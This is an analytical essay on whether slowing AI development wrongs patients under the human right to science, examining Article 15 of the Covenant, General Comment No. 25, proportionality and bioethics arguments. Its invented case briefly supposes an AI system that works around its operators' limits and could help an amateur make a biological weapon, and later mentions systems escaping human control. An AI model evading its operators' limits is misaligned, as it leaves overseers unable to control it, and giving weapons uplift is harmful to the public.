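# The right to benefit from scientific progress as an argument against slowing AI

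## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

The right to benefit from scientific progress, which lawyers usually call the right to science, is a human right under Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (the Covenant), a 1966 treaty. Some opponents of restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that slowing AI wrongs the people AI would have cured or enriched, and the right to science is an obvious possible legal basis for that complaint. Supporters of restrictions answer that people also have a claim to safety, which the hope of a cure cannot override. Others read the right as requiring governments to share the gains of science more fairly, however quickly those gains arrive.

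In a hypothetical version of the dispute, a company has finished training an AI system more powerful than any on the market. The company's tests suggest that the system could help an amateur make a biological weapon and that it sometimes works around its operators' limits. The government orders a one-year delay so that outside experts can study the system. A woman has a cancer that no existing drug controls, and her doctors expect her to live about a year. Because the company has promised that the system will speed up the search for new drugs, she says the delay will kill her. A government minister replies that the delay protects millions of people, including her, from a system that nobody yet understands.

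Part of what the woman says is a prediction of a kind that experts disagree about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The president of the rival developer OpenAI expects major medical advances within about eighteen months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026). But Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and other doctors call a cure for cancer within a decade impossible. If the doctors are right, this patient would probably die with or without the delay. Other patients could still make the moral complaint, because delaying even a modest treatment by a year would make it too late for some of them.

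### What "slowing AI" covers

How much the patient loses depends on what the government does, and people use the phrase "slowing AI" for different measures. The mildest is required testing before release, which delays a finished system while the developer or outsiders examine it. Under a licensing scheme, the developer also needs permission, which an authority may refuse. A speed limit leaves existing systems on sale but caps how fast companies build stronger ones. A fixed-term halt stops development for a stated period. Some campaigners want a halt that ends only when a condition is met. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) includes a photograph of marchers in London who called for a pause until legislation on safety and democratic control is in place. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would permanently ban the most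 powerful systems.

Real proposals combine these. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei listed five elements for a law on the most capable models: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies with employees' access, a speed limit to prevent full "recursive self-improvement" (AI building ever stronger AI), and a slower pace of progress overall. He rejected stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Only if the talks failed would he resume, as slowly as competition with China allows. People use these terms loosely, which causes confusion. Gardels describes Amodei's plan as a "prudent pause", although Amodei had written that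 pacing does not mean halting the training of models.

The scope of a slowdown matters as much as its length. Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, points out that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI, most of them for narrow tasks such as spotting strokes on scans. Newton, who runs a company that assembles patients' medical records, cites a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. The AI-supported readings detected 29% more cancers with no increase in false alarms. The trial is good evidence for the screening software but weak evidence against slowing the most capable general models, because the screening software would stay in use. Newton partly concedes this by asking advocates of a slowdown to write an exemption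 for medicine. Such an exemption would help a woman waiting for a mammogram, but it would do less for the cancer patient in the invented case. She is waiting for a discovery that she thinks requires a stronger general system, which the government wants to delay.

### The public argument in late 2026

Calls for a slowdown now come from the people who build AI. More than 1,000 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier" (Thompson, 2026, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*). In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest at what he called a race to superintelligence. Amodei replied to him and four days later published his first essay, which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed, though Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, allow that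 the motives may be partly self-serving. President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), while China has dismissed the companies' proposal as a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar, 2026, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*). So far Washington has a voluntary accord, reached on 29 September between the White House and six companies, that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In a September survey of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another poll that month found that Americans want to slow AI development but not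 to stop it (CBS News, 2026, *Will AI harm humans?*).

### Claims and duties

If the patient has a right to benefit from scientific progress, majority support for slowing AI is not enough to defeat her claim. Rights are supposed to hold even when most people would gain by ignoring them, so much of the dispute depends on what it means to have one.

The usual analysis of rights goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). A right, in the sense that matters here, is a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to her to pay them, so she is the one with a grievance if the employer doesn't pay. The patient asserts a benefit claim, which is a claim not to be deprived of the medical or economic gains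 that AI would bring. The minister appeals to safety claims, which are people's claims not to be exposed to serious harm by the building or use of AI.

Hohfeld distinguished claims from privileges, a difference that is easy to miss because ordinary English calls both "rights". A person has a privilege to do something when she has no duty not to do it. Anyone may pick up a shell on the beach, but nobody has to leave one there for others to find. The patient surely has a privilege to take a drug that an AI system helped to design, if someone lawfully offers it to her. But that privilege does not oblige a company to develop the drug, or the government to let the company release the system. To establish either duty, she needs a claim, and she has to say whom it is against.

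The matching duty may be negative or positive. A negative duty requires someone to refrain from something, such as harming a person or blocking the help that reaches her. A positive duty requires someone to do or provide something, such as funding a treatment. The patient may be asking only that the government not block a treatment, which would be a negative duty, or that somebody find the treatment and get it to her, which would be a positive one. Safety claims also come in both forms, since a developer may have a duty not to release a dangerous system and a government may have a duty to inspect it.

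Many people think negative duties are more secure than positive ones, because everyone can meet them at once by leaving other people alone, whereas positive duties may together require more than a society can afford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein observe that enforcing a right against assault takes police and courts, which may cost more than welfare payments. Henry Shue argues that securing a positive right, such as the right to enough food, can be just as urgent as securing a negative one. So an opponent of the patient cannot defeat her claim merely by calling it positive. He can still point out that it requires someone to supply something that does not yet exist, which is harder than supplying food.

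Suppose the government is right to order the delay. Then either the patient has a genuine claim that stronger claims override, or she never had a claim that covered this case.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended the first kind of description for conflicts between rights. In the encyclopedia's example, a starving man eats a pie that its owner has left to cool on a windowsill. He may be entitled to eat it, but he should still apologise and, if he can, pay for it. Thomson took this remaining obligation as a sign that the owner's right still applied. In her terms, the man permissibly *infringed* the right but did not *violate* it. Philosophers called specificationists prefer the second description. They hold that rights never truly conflict because every right has its exceptions built in, so the owner's right to the pie never extended to keeping it from a starving man.

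In the AI case, this difference affects what the government may owe the patient. If safety claims override her claim to benefit, the government may still owe her an honest account of its reasons, and perhaps compensation or early access once the tests are over. If her claim never applied, the delay is her misfortune and nobody has to make amends for it. The second answer is more convenient for a government, but it has a weakness that Thomson and Joel Feinberg identified in specificationism generally. When the exceptions are part of the right, nobody knows what the right covers until the dispute is over, so the right cannot help to settle it. An official who says the right to science never covered dangerous systems must still show that this system is dangerous enough to count. The Covenant lets states limit the rights it contains, under conditions that a court or treaty body can examine.

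### Rights arguments and welfare arguments

The discussion so far has been about a rights argument, that a slowdown wrongs the patient as an individual. Much of the public debate is instead about a welfare argument, which depends on whether a slowdown would leave the world better or worse off in total. Either argument can succeed when the other fails, because a slowdown could, for example, wrong the patient while leaving the world better off overall.

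Suppose, using made-up figures, that a year's delay would cause 10,000 deaths through late treatments but would also lower the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by one in a thousand. The delay would then prevent an expected 100 million × 0.001, or 100,000, deaths, ten times as many as it would cause. On the welfare argument, delay is clearly the better policy. Yet one of the 10,000 could accept all these figures and still object that the government had no right to sacrifice her for the others. If the delay instead caused more deaths than it prevented, it would be a bad policy, but it would wrong nobody unless somebody had a duty to the people who died.

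In practice the two arguments appear together. Newton cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, a total that covers all such errors, not only those AI would prevent. A few paragraphs later the column describes a woman whose tumour is left until another round of screening, and she sounds like someone with a grievance. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), Tristan Harris describes the same mixture without endorsing it. If AI could cure cancer, the argument runs, then anyone who slows it down is "essentially letting people die", and the dead fill an "invisible graveyard". The graveyard refers to the number of deaths, while "letting people die" accuses whoever slows AI down. The investor Marc Andreessen made that accusation harsher in 2023 when he called such deaths "a form of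 murder".

Welfare arguments are just as common among supporters of restrictions. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with the stakes of regulating it too little. She may well be right, but comparing the stakes does not establish whether a patient who believes the government has wronged her has a claim against it.

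Instrumental theorists, including John Stuart Mill, justify rights by the good that comes of respecting them, so they would say that arguments from rights and arguments from costs and benefits ultimately rest on the same basis. Status theorists hold that people have rights because of what people are, whatever the consequences. On Mill's view, a right to science that regularly led to disaster would need to be revised. Even so, a patient who has a right under the existing rules can claim that the government must respect it, and a new calculation of costs and benefits does not automatically release the government from that duty.

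### Three positions and four questions

Three positions on the patient's complaint recur in the argument.

- Restriction wrongs those whom AI would save. They hold benefit claims, and a government that holds back a system which would have helped them breaches a duty to each of them.
- Benefit claims cannot offset safety claims. Nobody may expose other people to serious harm in order to cure a third person, so the patient's need, however desperate, does not make the release permissible.
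- The right to science demands fairer sharing. It requires governments to bring the gains of science to people who now go without them, and it sets no speed at which new systems must appear.

The disagreement between them comes down to four questions.

1. Does a restriction block help that was on its way to the patient, or does it merely fail to give her help? Her complaint is much stronger if the government stands between her and a willing helper.
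2. Who owes her the benefits of AI? Her own government, foreign governments and the company that built the system are all candidates, and each can point to the others.
3. Do people whom nobody can identify hold claims? The woman in the invented case can speak for herself, but most of those who would die because of a delay, or in an AI disaster, are people nobody can pick out beforehand.
4. How many lives would a delay cost? The answer depends on how soon AI would produce treatments, how quickly those treatments would reach patients, and what the delay would do to the chance of a catastrophe.

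## What Article 15 says and when it allows restrictions

The right to science goes back to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948. The article, reprinted in Porsdam and Porsdam Mann's *The Right to Science*, gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life, to enjoy the arts and "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The Declaration was a statement of principles. Governments made the right to science treaty law in Article 15 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), which came into force in 1976. Four of Article 15's provisions concern science.

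- Under paragraph 1(b), states recognise everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications".
- Under paragraph 2, they must take steps towards that right, including whatever is "necessary for the conservation, the development and the diffusion of science and culture".
- Under paragraph 3, they undertake to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity".
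- Under paragraph 4, they recognise the value of "international contacts and co-operation in the scientific and cultural fields".

A patient who objects to a delay will point to the words "progress" and "development" in Article 15, which commit states to moving science forward but set no speed and no deadline for any particular technology.

### What the drafters argued about

The drafters of the Declaration worked just after a war in which governments had used science for mass killing. *Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas, 2023) reproduces an early draft declaration, dated 31 December 1945, that combined a right to share in the benefits of discoveries with a state duty to protect citizens against uses of science that create "fear and unrest". Neither Article 27 nor Article 15 explicitly states such a duty.

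The Soviet delegation proposed adding that science must serve progress, democracy and peace. Most delegates refused because they feared that governments would use those goals as an excuse to control scientists (Yu, 2025, *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science*). The Soviets tried again with the Covenant and lost again. Delegates also disagreed about what the right should give people who are not scientists. At one stage the word "benefits" was dropped from the draft, and Guy Pérez Cisneros of Cuba persuaded the others to restore it, arguing that not everyone has the gifts to advance science. Without his amendment, the cancer patient in the invented case would have much less to cite.

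In *Look before you leap*, Donders and Plozza (2023) infer from these debates that states wanted to leave research itself free while directing its results towards human interests. They also think the word "benefits" suggests that the drafters did not mean to protect harmful science. The distinction between research and its uses recurs throughout the later interpretation of Article 15, but it fits AI badly because researchers learn what a larger model can do by training one, and when the experiment ends they have a nearly finished product.

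### Which countries are bound, and by what

The Covenant binds China but not the United States. Verdragenbank's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists China as having ratified on 27 March 2001 and the United States as having signed on 5 October 1977 but never ratified. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, India, South Korea and Israel are all parties, and no state has entered a reservation to the provisions on science.

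A state that has only signed must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to provide the rights in it. So if the government in the invented case is American, the patient has no claim under the Covenant, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies. She could instead invoke the Universal Declaration, which Yu notes many commentators now regard as customary international law. Such law binds states through their general practice and needs no ratification. The argument is weak for this right because custom depends on state practice, and Besson (2023), in *Anticipation under the human right to science*, finds that state practice has never matched the right.

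The fullest guide to what Article 15 means is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020), which explains how the Committee understands a right whose observance it monitors. Yu calls the comment an authoritative interpretation. Donders and Plozza class it as a subsidiary means of interpretation, which helps in reading the treaty but creates no new obligations. These descriptions are compatible, because a court applying Article 15 would probably start from the comment but could depart from it. The Committee admits that states give science less attention than almost anything else in their reports, so it had few examples to generalise from. It published the comment in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

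*Considering the Right to Enjoy the Benefits of Scientific Progress* (Bidault, 2021) reports that a draft of January 2020 proposed the single term "human right to science", which the Committee then dropped. The final version refers to a right to participate in scientific progress as well as to enjoy its benefits, based partly on the French, Spanish and Russian texts of the Declaration, which use verbs meaning "participate" where the English has "share". The Committee interprets the right as including a say in decisions about the direction of science. Citizens who campaign to slow AI can therefore claim to be exercising the right to science, just as the patient does.

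### What states owe

The Committee divides the right into freedoms and entitlements. People are free to take part in scientific progress and to do research without undue interference, and they are entitled to enjoy the benefits of science without discrimination. The freedoms and the entitlements both place negative and positive duties on states.

If a government slowed AI by stopping engineers from training a model, the engineers could appeal to the freedom of research, while a patient who wants what their work might produce would rely on the entitlement. Much of what the Committee writes about entitlements concerns access to applications that already exist. The passage that would help her most is on "availability", where the Committee explains that scientific progress must actually be taking place and that states should ensure that it happens. A government that shut down medical research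 would plainly fail this requirement, but it is much less clear that delaying one promising route to new drugs would also be a failure.

The minister can reply by citing "quality", which is on the same list of essential elements. The Committee defines it to include regulation and certification where these are necessary for the responsible development and use of science. On this definition, testing a system before release would be part of what the state owes people under the right to science. This is close to the specificationist view, in which safety is built into the right. But elsewhere the Committee treats restrictions as limits that a state must justify, which is closer to Thomson's view.

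States' duties fall under three verbs standard in human rights law. To *respect* the right, a state must not interfere with its enjoyment, directly or indirectly. The Committee's examples include ending censorship and lifting obstacles to international collaboration between scientists, unless the state can justify them. To *protect* it, a state must stop others from interfering, such as laboratories that discriminate or researchers who experiment on people without informed consent. To *fulfil* it, a state must pass laws, spend money and provide remedies. It should fund science and use the maximum of its available resources to overcome what keeps people from benefiting from new technologies.

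The patient's complaint fits best under the duty to respect, because the government has intervened to stop something. If she argued instead that the government had failed to fulfil the right, a minister could answer that the state is pursuing cures by funding hospitals and universities, since the Committee gives states wide discretion in how they realise the right. A positive duty to advance medicine rarely settles whether a company may release a particular AI system this year.

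She might also call the delay a step backwards. Article 2 of the Covenant requires states to realise its rights progressively, as their resources allow. The Committee also applies what it calls a strong presumption against "retrogressive measures". Its examples are removing programmes necessary for the development of science, creating barriers to scientific education, information or citizen participation, and changing laws in ways that reduce international collaboration. A state that takes such a step in exceptional circumstances must show that the step is necessary and proportionate, keep it only as long as necessary, and ensure that disadvantaged groups are not disproportionately affected.

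None of these examples is a safety rule. Delaying a system that nobody yet uses leaves people with everything they had before, so it looks more like slower progress than a step backwards. Cancelling a public programme of AI drug research, or passing a law that barred scientists from working with foreign colleagues, would come closer to the Committee's examples and might count as retrogressive.

### The Article 4 test

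Article 15 has no limitation clause, so the Covenant's general clause, Article 4, applies. It allows a state to limit a right only by law, only so far as the limit is compatible with the nature of the right, and "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". The Committee adds that the limit must be proportionate.

The requirement that a restriction be set by law is fairly easy to meet. Donders and Plozza report that international bodies accept unwritten law as well as statutes, as long as the rules are not arbitrary and people can find them and foresee their effect. An act of parliament that sets out when a regulator may delay an AI system would qualify, but a minister's informal threat to the company would not, because it gives no one a rule to follow.

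Article 4 allows restrictions only to promote the general welfare, a narrower purpose than it sounds. The Covenant's sister treaty on civil and political rights lets states restrict free expression for the sake of national security, public order, public health, morals or the rights of others. According to Donders and Plozza, the drafters of Article 4 deliberately left out such aims as national security, public order and the rights of others because they saw no good reason to limit a right such as food or health on those grounds. A restriction meant to prevent an epidemic that an AI system helped someone to start would serve the general welfare on almost any reading, but one meant to keep a lead over a rival power would be harder to defend. Although Article 4 does not mention security or the rights of others, Donders and Plozza argue that they should count as grounds for limiting the right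 to science, which would make restrictions easier for a government to justify.

The Committee considers a restriction compatible with the nature of the right only if it leaves the core of the right intact. The core obligations it lists include ensuring access to applications of science that are critical to the right to health. A slowdown that switched off AI software already reading mammograms could breach this obligation. The obligation is much harder to apply to a drug that nobody has discovered, because a state cannot ensure access to an application that does not yet exist.

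Most disputes about AI would be decided on proportionality. If several measures could reasonably achieve the aim, the Committee requires the one that least restricts economic, social and cultural rights. The patient could therefore defeat a twelve-month delay by showing that six months of testing would teach the experts as much. Merely proposing a voluntary code would not be enough, because a milder measure must also work.

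The burdens on the right must also not outweigh the benefits of the limit. In the made-up figures used earlier, the delay prevented ten times as many deaths as it caused, so the government would pass this part of the test, though it would fail if the delay caused more deaths than it prevented. The number of lives therefore matters to the patient's rights argument as well as to the welfare argument.

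### Research and its uses

According to the Committee, states may restrict applications of science to guarantee the safety and quality of products. They may also regulate how scientists carry out research, particularly to protect the people on whom they experiment. But the Committee places "a strict burden of justification" on states that limit the content of research.

The Committee doesn't define "content", but the contrast suggests that it means what scientists may investigate rather than how they work. A ban on studying AI systems that improve themselves would limit what a company may investigate, so it would need a much stronger justification than a rule that the company must train its models in a secure facility, which concerns how it works.

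The comment's closest parallel to an AI halt is its discussion of controlled drugs. International drug conventions class some substances as harmful and without medical value, which hampers research on them. The Committee observes that some of these classifications had insufficient scientific support, and it cites evidence that cannabis can treat certain epilepsies. It treats the research bans as limits on the right to science that must pass the Article 4 test, but it does not declare them unlawful. It asks states to weigh the bans against the right to health and tells them to review their policies regularly. An opponent of an AI halt can fairly ask that the halt also be backed by evidence of the danger, weighed against lost treatments and given a date for review. A supporter can fairly reply that the Committee asked for justification and did not demand that the bans end, even though the medical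 benefit was already visible.

The Committee makes the same division between research and use when it discusses the precautionary principle. Under its definition, when an action or policy may lead to unacceptable harm and full scientific certainty is lacking, "actions will be taken to avoid or diminish that harm". Harm is unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without adequate consideration of the human rights of those affected.

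A dangerous AI system could meet all of these descriptions, and meeting any one is enough. The minister can therefore act on a serious possibility that the system would help an amateur make a biological weapon, without having to prove that it would.

In the next paragraph the Committee adds that the principle "should not hinder and prevent scientific progress". It acknowledges that applying the principle to research is controversial, since any limit on research must still pass the Article 4 test, and that states apply it more broadly to the uses of research. The patient can therefore quote this paragraph to the minister, who can reply with the one before it. The Committee gives no rule for choosing between them. In controversial cases it wants the risks and potential benefits made public, so that society can openly deliberate and decide whether the risks are acceptable.

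The patient might even use the precautionary principle to argue against the delay. The definition covers a harmful "policy" as well as a harmful action, and a delay is a policy. She could say that if the delay may lead to thousands of deaths, the principle rules it out. This is a fair reading of the words, but it works only if the delay causes those deaths, and the minister will say that cancer does.

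Donders and Plozza try to reduce the conflict by applying precaution within the limits of Article 4, so a state that acts on uncertain evidence must still choose necessary and proportionate measures. They would divide the burden of proof between the state, which must justify its restriction, and those who want to proceed, who must show that the possible harms stay within justifiable bounds. This would help the minister, because the company knows more about its system than he does. But it goes beyond the comment, which places the strict burden for limiting the content of research on states alone.

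They also argue that states may sometimes have a duty to limit science. If a state knows, or ought to know, that an activity endangers public health or other people's rights, it should act. A government that let the company release its system unexamined might then wrong the people the system harmed. Besson explains that the usual standard for such duties is due diligence, which requires a state to make a reasonable effort, though not necessarily to succeed, when it could have foreseen the harm and done something about it. In human rights law, she adds, the duty usually extends only to "real" and "immediate" risks. Tests showing that a finished system helps amateurs make weapons could meet that standard. A forecast that some future system will escape human control would be less likely to meet it, though a state might still be allowed to act on the forecast.

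### What the comment says about AI

The Committee places AI first in a list of fast-moving technologies that also includes robotics, genetic engineering and quantum computers. It expects large gains in productivity from AI and new cures from biotechnology. It also warns of unemployment, deeper inequality and algorithms that reinforce discrimination. It says states must expand the benefits and reduce the risks at the same time, but concedes there are "no easy solutions".

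The Committee first recommends international cooperation. It says these technologies "need global regulations" because fragmented national responses would leave gaps in governance and widen the divide between countries. It then asks that decisions about the technologies be made within a human rights framework, so that AI systems don't discriminate, their decisions can be explained and someone is accountable. It also says governments should require technology companies to check their own effects on human rights. Finally, it asks for retraining for people who lose their jobs and for regulation of who owns and controls data.

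In a separate passage on international cooperation, the Committee lists AI-based autonomous weapons with climate change and nuclear weapons among the most acute risks to the world, and urges states to make multilateral agreements to prevent or reduce these risks. This is the comment's strongest support for an international slowdown. But the Committee does not discuss AI systems that evade their operators or general systems that help amateurs make biological weapons, and it does not mention a pause. A government could follow every recommendation in these paragraphs without limiting how fast its companies train new models.

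Yu reads the comment as leaning towards restraint. He argues that the right to science can do more to constrain generative AI than to enable it, because the drafters were reacting to wartime abuses and the Committee asks for regulation and precaution. He acknowledges that the right seems at first to call for more AI development, since everyone is to share in the benefits. He is right that Article 15 does not permit unrestricted development. But most of the AI measures that the Committee proposes would regulate how companies use their systems without necessarily delaying the development of stronger ones.

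### Why the right does not settle the matter

Besson sees the tension between progress and safety as part of the right itself. She calls it a "dualist" right because it protects people's interest both in the good effects of science and in being protected from the bad ones. States therefore have a duty to anticipate both kinds of effect. A government would neglect half of that duty if it studied only the catastrophes an AI system might cause or only the cures it might produce.

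Besson thinks the Committee handled this duty badly. It borrowed its definition of precaution from UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, which had not written it for human rights law. It also adopted a cost-benefit approach in which officials maximise benefits and minimise risks. She objects that human rights exist partly to protect people against the majority, and that this approach turns their interests into quantities to be traded. Both sides of the AI dispute could make the same objection. The patient can say that the government has counted her as an acceptable loss, and someone whom an AI system might kill can say the same of a government that releases the system for the sake of cures.

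The objection is serious, but it comes without a replacement test. A state that must choose between exposing some people to danger and delaying help for others has to compare the two somehow. Besson emphasizes who decides. She warns against leaving the assessment to scientists, because calls for more certainty about a risky technology encourage more research on it, which can entrench the technology before anyone has judged whether to have it. She wants the public to take part as equals, and her examples include citizens' juries on genome editing and Swiss popular votes on research bans and moratoria. She evidently doesn't think a moratorium violates the right to science merely because it stops research.

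Yu reaches a related conclusion from debates over patents and copyright, where campaigners often invoke human rights in the hope of ending the argument. He reports that people who wanted wider access to protected works and inventions were disappointed that the Committee's comments did not always support their position. He also cites the legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon, who warned that treating every controversy as a clash of rights makes compromise harder. The right to science is especially ill suited to ending arguments, because both sides can invoke it, and it can enable a technology in one dispute and constrain it in the next.

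On the Committee's reading, the patient can demand that a government bound by the Covenant justify the delay. The government must show her the law it acted under, the danger it hopes to prevent, and why a shorter or narrower measure would not do. If it cannot, the delay breaches the right to science, even if ministers sincerely fear AI. If it can, she has no right under Article 15 to have the system released, even though she may die because of the delay. Whether slowing AI violates the right to science therefore depends on the evidence about the particular system and restriction.

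## The case that slowing AI wrongs the people it would save

Even if the government could justify its delay under Article 15, the patient could still call it a moral wrong. Marc Andreessen made the harshest version of that complaint in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on 16 October 2023. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his line that AI "can save lives — if we let it". Fortune (2023) reports his further claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that a death which a blocked AI system could have prevented is "a form of murder". He seems to stand by the essay, since on 1 January 2026 his venture capital firm reissued a podcast in which its two founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), answer listeners' questions about it.

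The day after Andreessen's manifesto appeared, a commentary in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what he had to say about the lives that AI might end. Both questions are still good ones. Most supporters of a slowdown want to slow general systems and would leave medical software alone.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, favours faster AI mainly because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. In the discussion below his essay, a reader suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing the large language models that worry people. Barnett replied that general-purpose agents able to do many human jobs would do far more for health, because medicine depends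 on the rest of the economy. He argued that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they also needed an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale. He thinks the same abilities make general agents both useful and dangerous.

The MRI example is good evidence that research money alone isn't enough, but it only weakly supports the claim that the missing industries would have to wait for the riskiest systems.

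Barnett is more moderate than Andreessen about the lives that AI might end. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in that decade. That figure looks too high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes, or some 600 million in a decade. His conclusion could still hold. With a population of eight billion, cutting the risk by one point would prevent 80 million expected deaths, so on this count the ten-year delay would be the worse choice if AI could have prevented more than about 13% of the decade's deaths.

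Barnett reaches this comparison by counting only people alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that extinction would also foreclose more than 10^23 future lives, so that even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs billions of lives saved by faster technology. Barnett objects that AI systems which destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, leaving the eight billion people alive today as the ones at risk. Anyone who thinks a civilisation of machines would be a poor substitute for a human one will not accept this. (Bostrom himself has since modelled the best time to launch advanced AI on the assumption that only existing people count.)

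### The older argument in bioethics

Bioethicists made the same complaint about medical research long before anyone made it about AI. In 2015 scientists reported the first use of gene editing in human embryos, and commentaries in *Nature* and *Science* called for others to hold back or stop. *The moral imperative to continue gene editing research on human embryos* (Savulescu, Pugh and colleagues, 2015) replied that about 6% of babies are born with a serious birth defect that is wholly or partly genetic, and that precise editing could spare nearly eight million children a year from such defects. It argued that scientists who intentionally refrain from life-saving research are "morally responsible for the foreseeable, avoidable deaths" of the people that research would have helped.

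Later that summer, Julian Savulescu, then a professor of practical ethics at Oxford, argued in *Should bioethics "get out of the way of research"?* (2015) that if a disease kills 100,000 people a year, then 100,000 people die for every year that a cure is late. He added that "we just cannot see whose lives" are lost.

He was defending the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had told bioethicists that their main moral goal should be to "get out of the way". In *The moral imperative for bioethics* (2015), Pinker cited an estimate that humanity lost 2.5 billion years of healthy life in 2010 to early death and disability from disease. He thought delaying an effective treatment by a year could mean death, suffering or disability for millions. He also rejected the idea that pausing to consider the long-term effects of research is prudent, arguing that nobody can predict technology more than a few years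 ahead.

That last argument is awkward to apply to AI. Pinker calls biomedical research "defiantly unpredictable" and lists celebrated cancer treatments, such as interferon, that proved disappointing. If forecasts of distant harm are worthless, forecasts that a particular AI system will lead to a cure for cancer deserve little more trust. Pinker also assumes that scientists can deal with foreseeable harms as they arise, because medical advances come slowly. People who want to slow AI fear that its advances will come too fast for that.

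Pinker and Savulescu both accepted some restrictions on research. Pinker agreed that individuals must be protected from identifiable harm, but thought existing safeguards were ample. Savulescu disagreed about the safeguards, citing the death of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial. He thought the researchers should have enrolled babies with the lethal form of the disease instead of patients with a mild form. He wanted ethics committees to block good research less often and catch bad research more often.

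The gene-editing paper is even stricter about use. Savulescu and his co-authors thought it would be highly unethical to bring an edited embryo to term unless scientists were very confident that the technique was safe. They defended the experiment itself partly because its embryos could never have become babies, so it was unclear how the study could harm anyone. An AI company can't claim as easily that its experiment is harmless, because the experiment leaves it with a nearly finished product.

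The British bioethicist John Harris argued more generally that everyone has a moral duty to support scientific research and even to take part in it. *Free Riders and Pious Sons* (Chan and Harris, 2008) defends this view against the philosopher Iain Brassington using two principles. The first is fairness, which requires people to support the institutions that sustain them, including research. A person who relies on vaccines tested on others, but would never join a trial or help pay for one, is a free rider. The second is the duty of rescue, which requires people to prevent harm to others, as research does. These principles give citizens a reason to pay for AI research into cancer. But the patient and the minister disagree about how much danger the research may create for people outside it, and the principles don't settle that question.

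According to *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing debate*, Harris and Savulescu take a utilitarian approach, on which the right action is the one that produces the most good. On this approach, there is no moral difference between killing people and letting them die, so failing to continue research that could save lives is equivalent to killing.

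If letting people die is as bad as killing them, that would support Andreessen's accusation. But the same accusation would apply to a government that fails to stop a dangerous system from killing people, and to anyone who spends money on a holiday that could have bought medicine for a stranger. The patient would then have no special grievance against the minister, who would cause deaths whatever he did and could only try to cause fewer.

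### Flanigan's right to self-medicate

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan gives the patient a better argument, because hers depends on individual rights as well as outcomes. Her paper *Three arguments against prescription requirements* (2012) begins with two people who have diabetes. Debbie's doctor advises insulin and she refuses it, as she is entitled to. Danny's doctor advises diet and exercise, but Danny would rather take insulin, and the law stops him from buying it without a prescription. Flanigan asks why the law allows Debbie's risky choice but not Danny's.

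Doctors must get a patient's informed consent before treating her. Flanigan finds three common justifications for this rule: it leads to better medical results on the whole, patients know better than doctors what is good for their lives overall, and people have authority over their own bodies even when they choose badly. She argues that each justification supports Danny as much as Debbie.

Her evidence on medical results is the weakest part of her case. She cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that deaths from poisoning were 50 to 100% higher in middle-income countries that enforced prescription rules than in those that did not. Countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much. But her argument that people have authority over their own bodies doesn't depend on this evidence, because it would give Danny the right to buy insulin even if buying it were a mistake.

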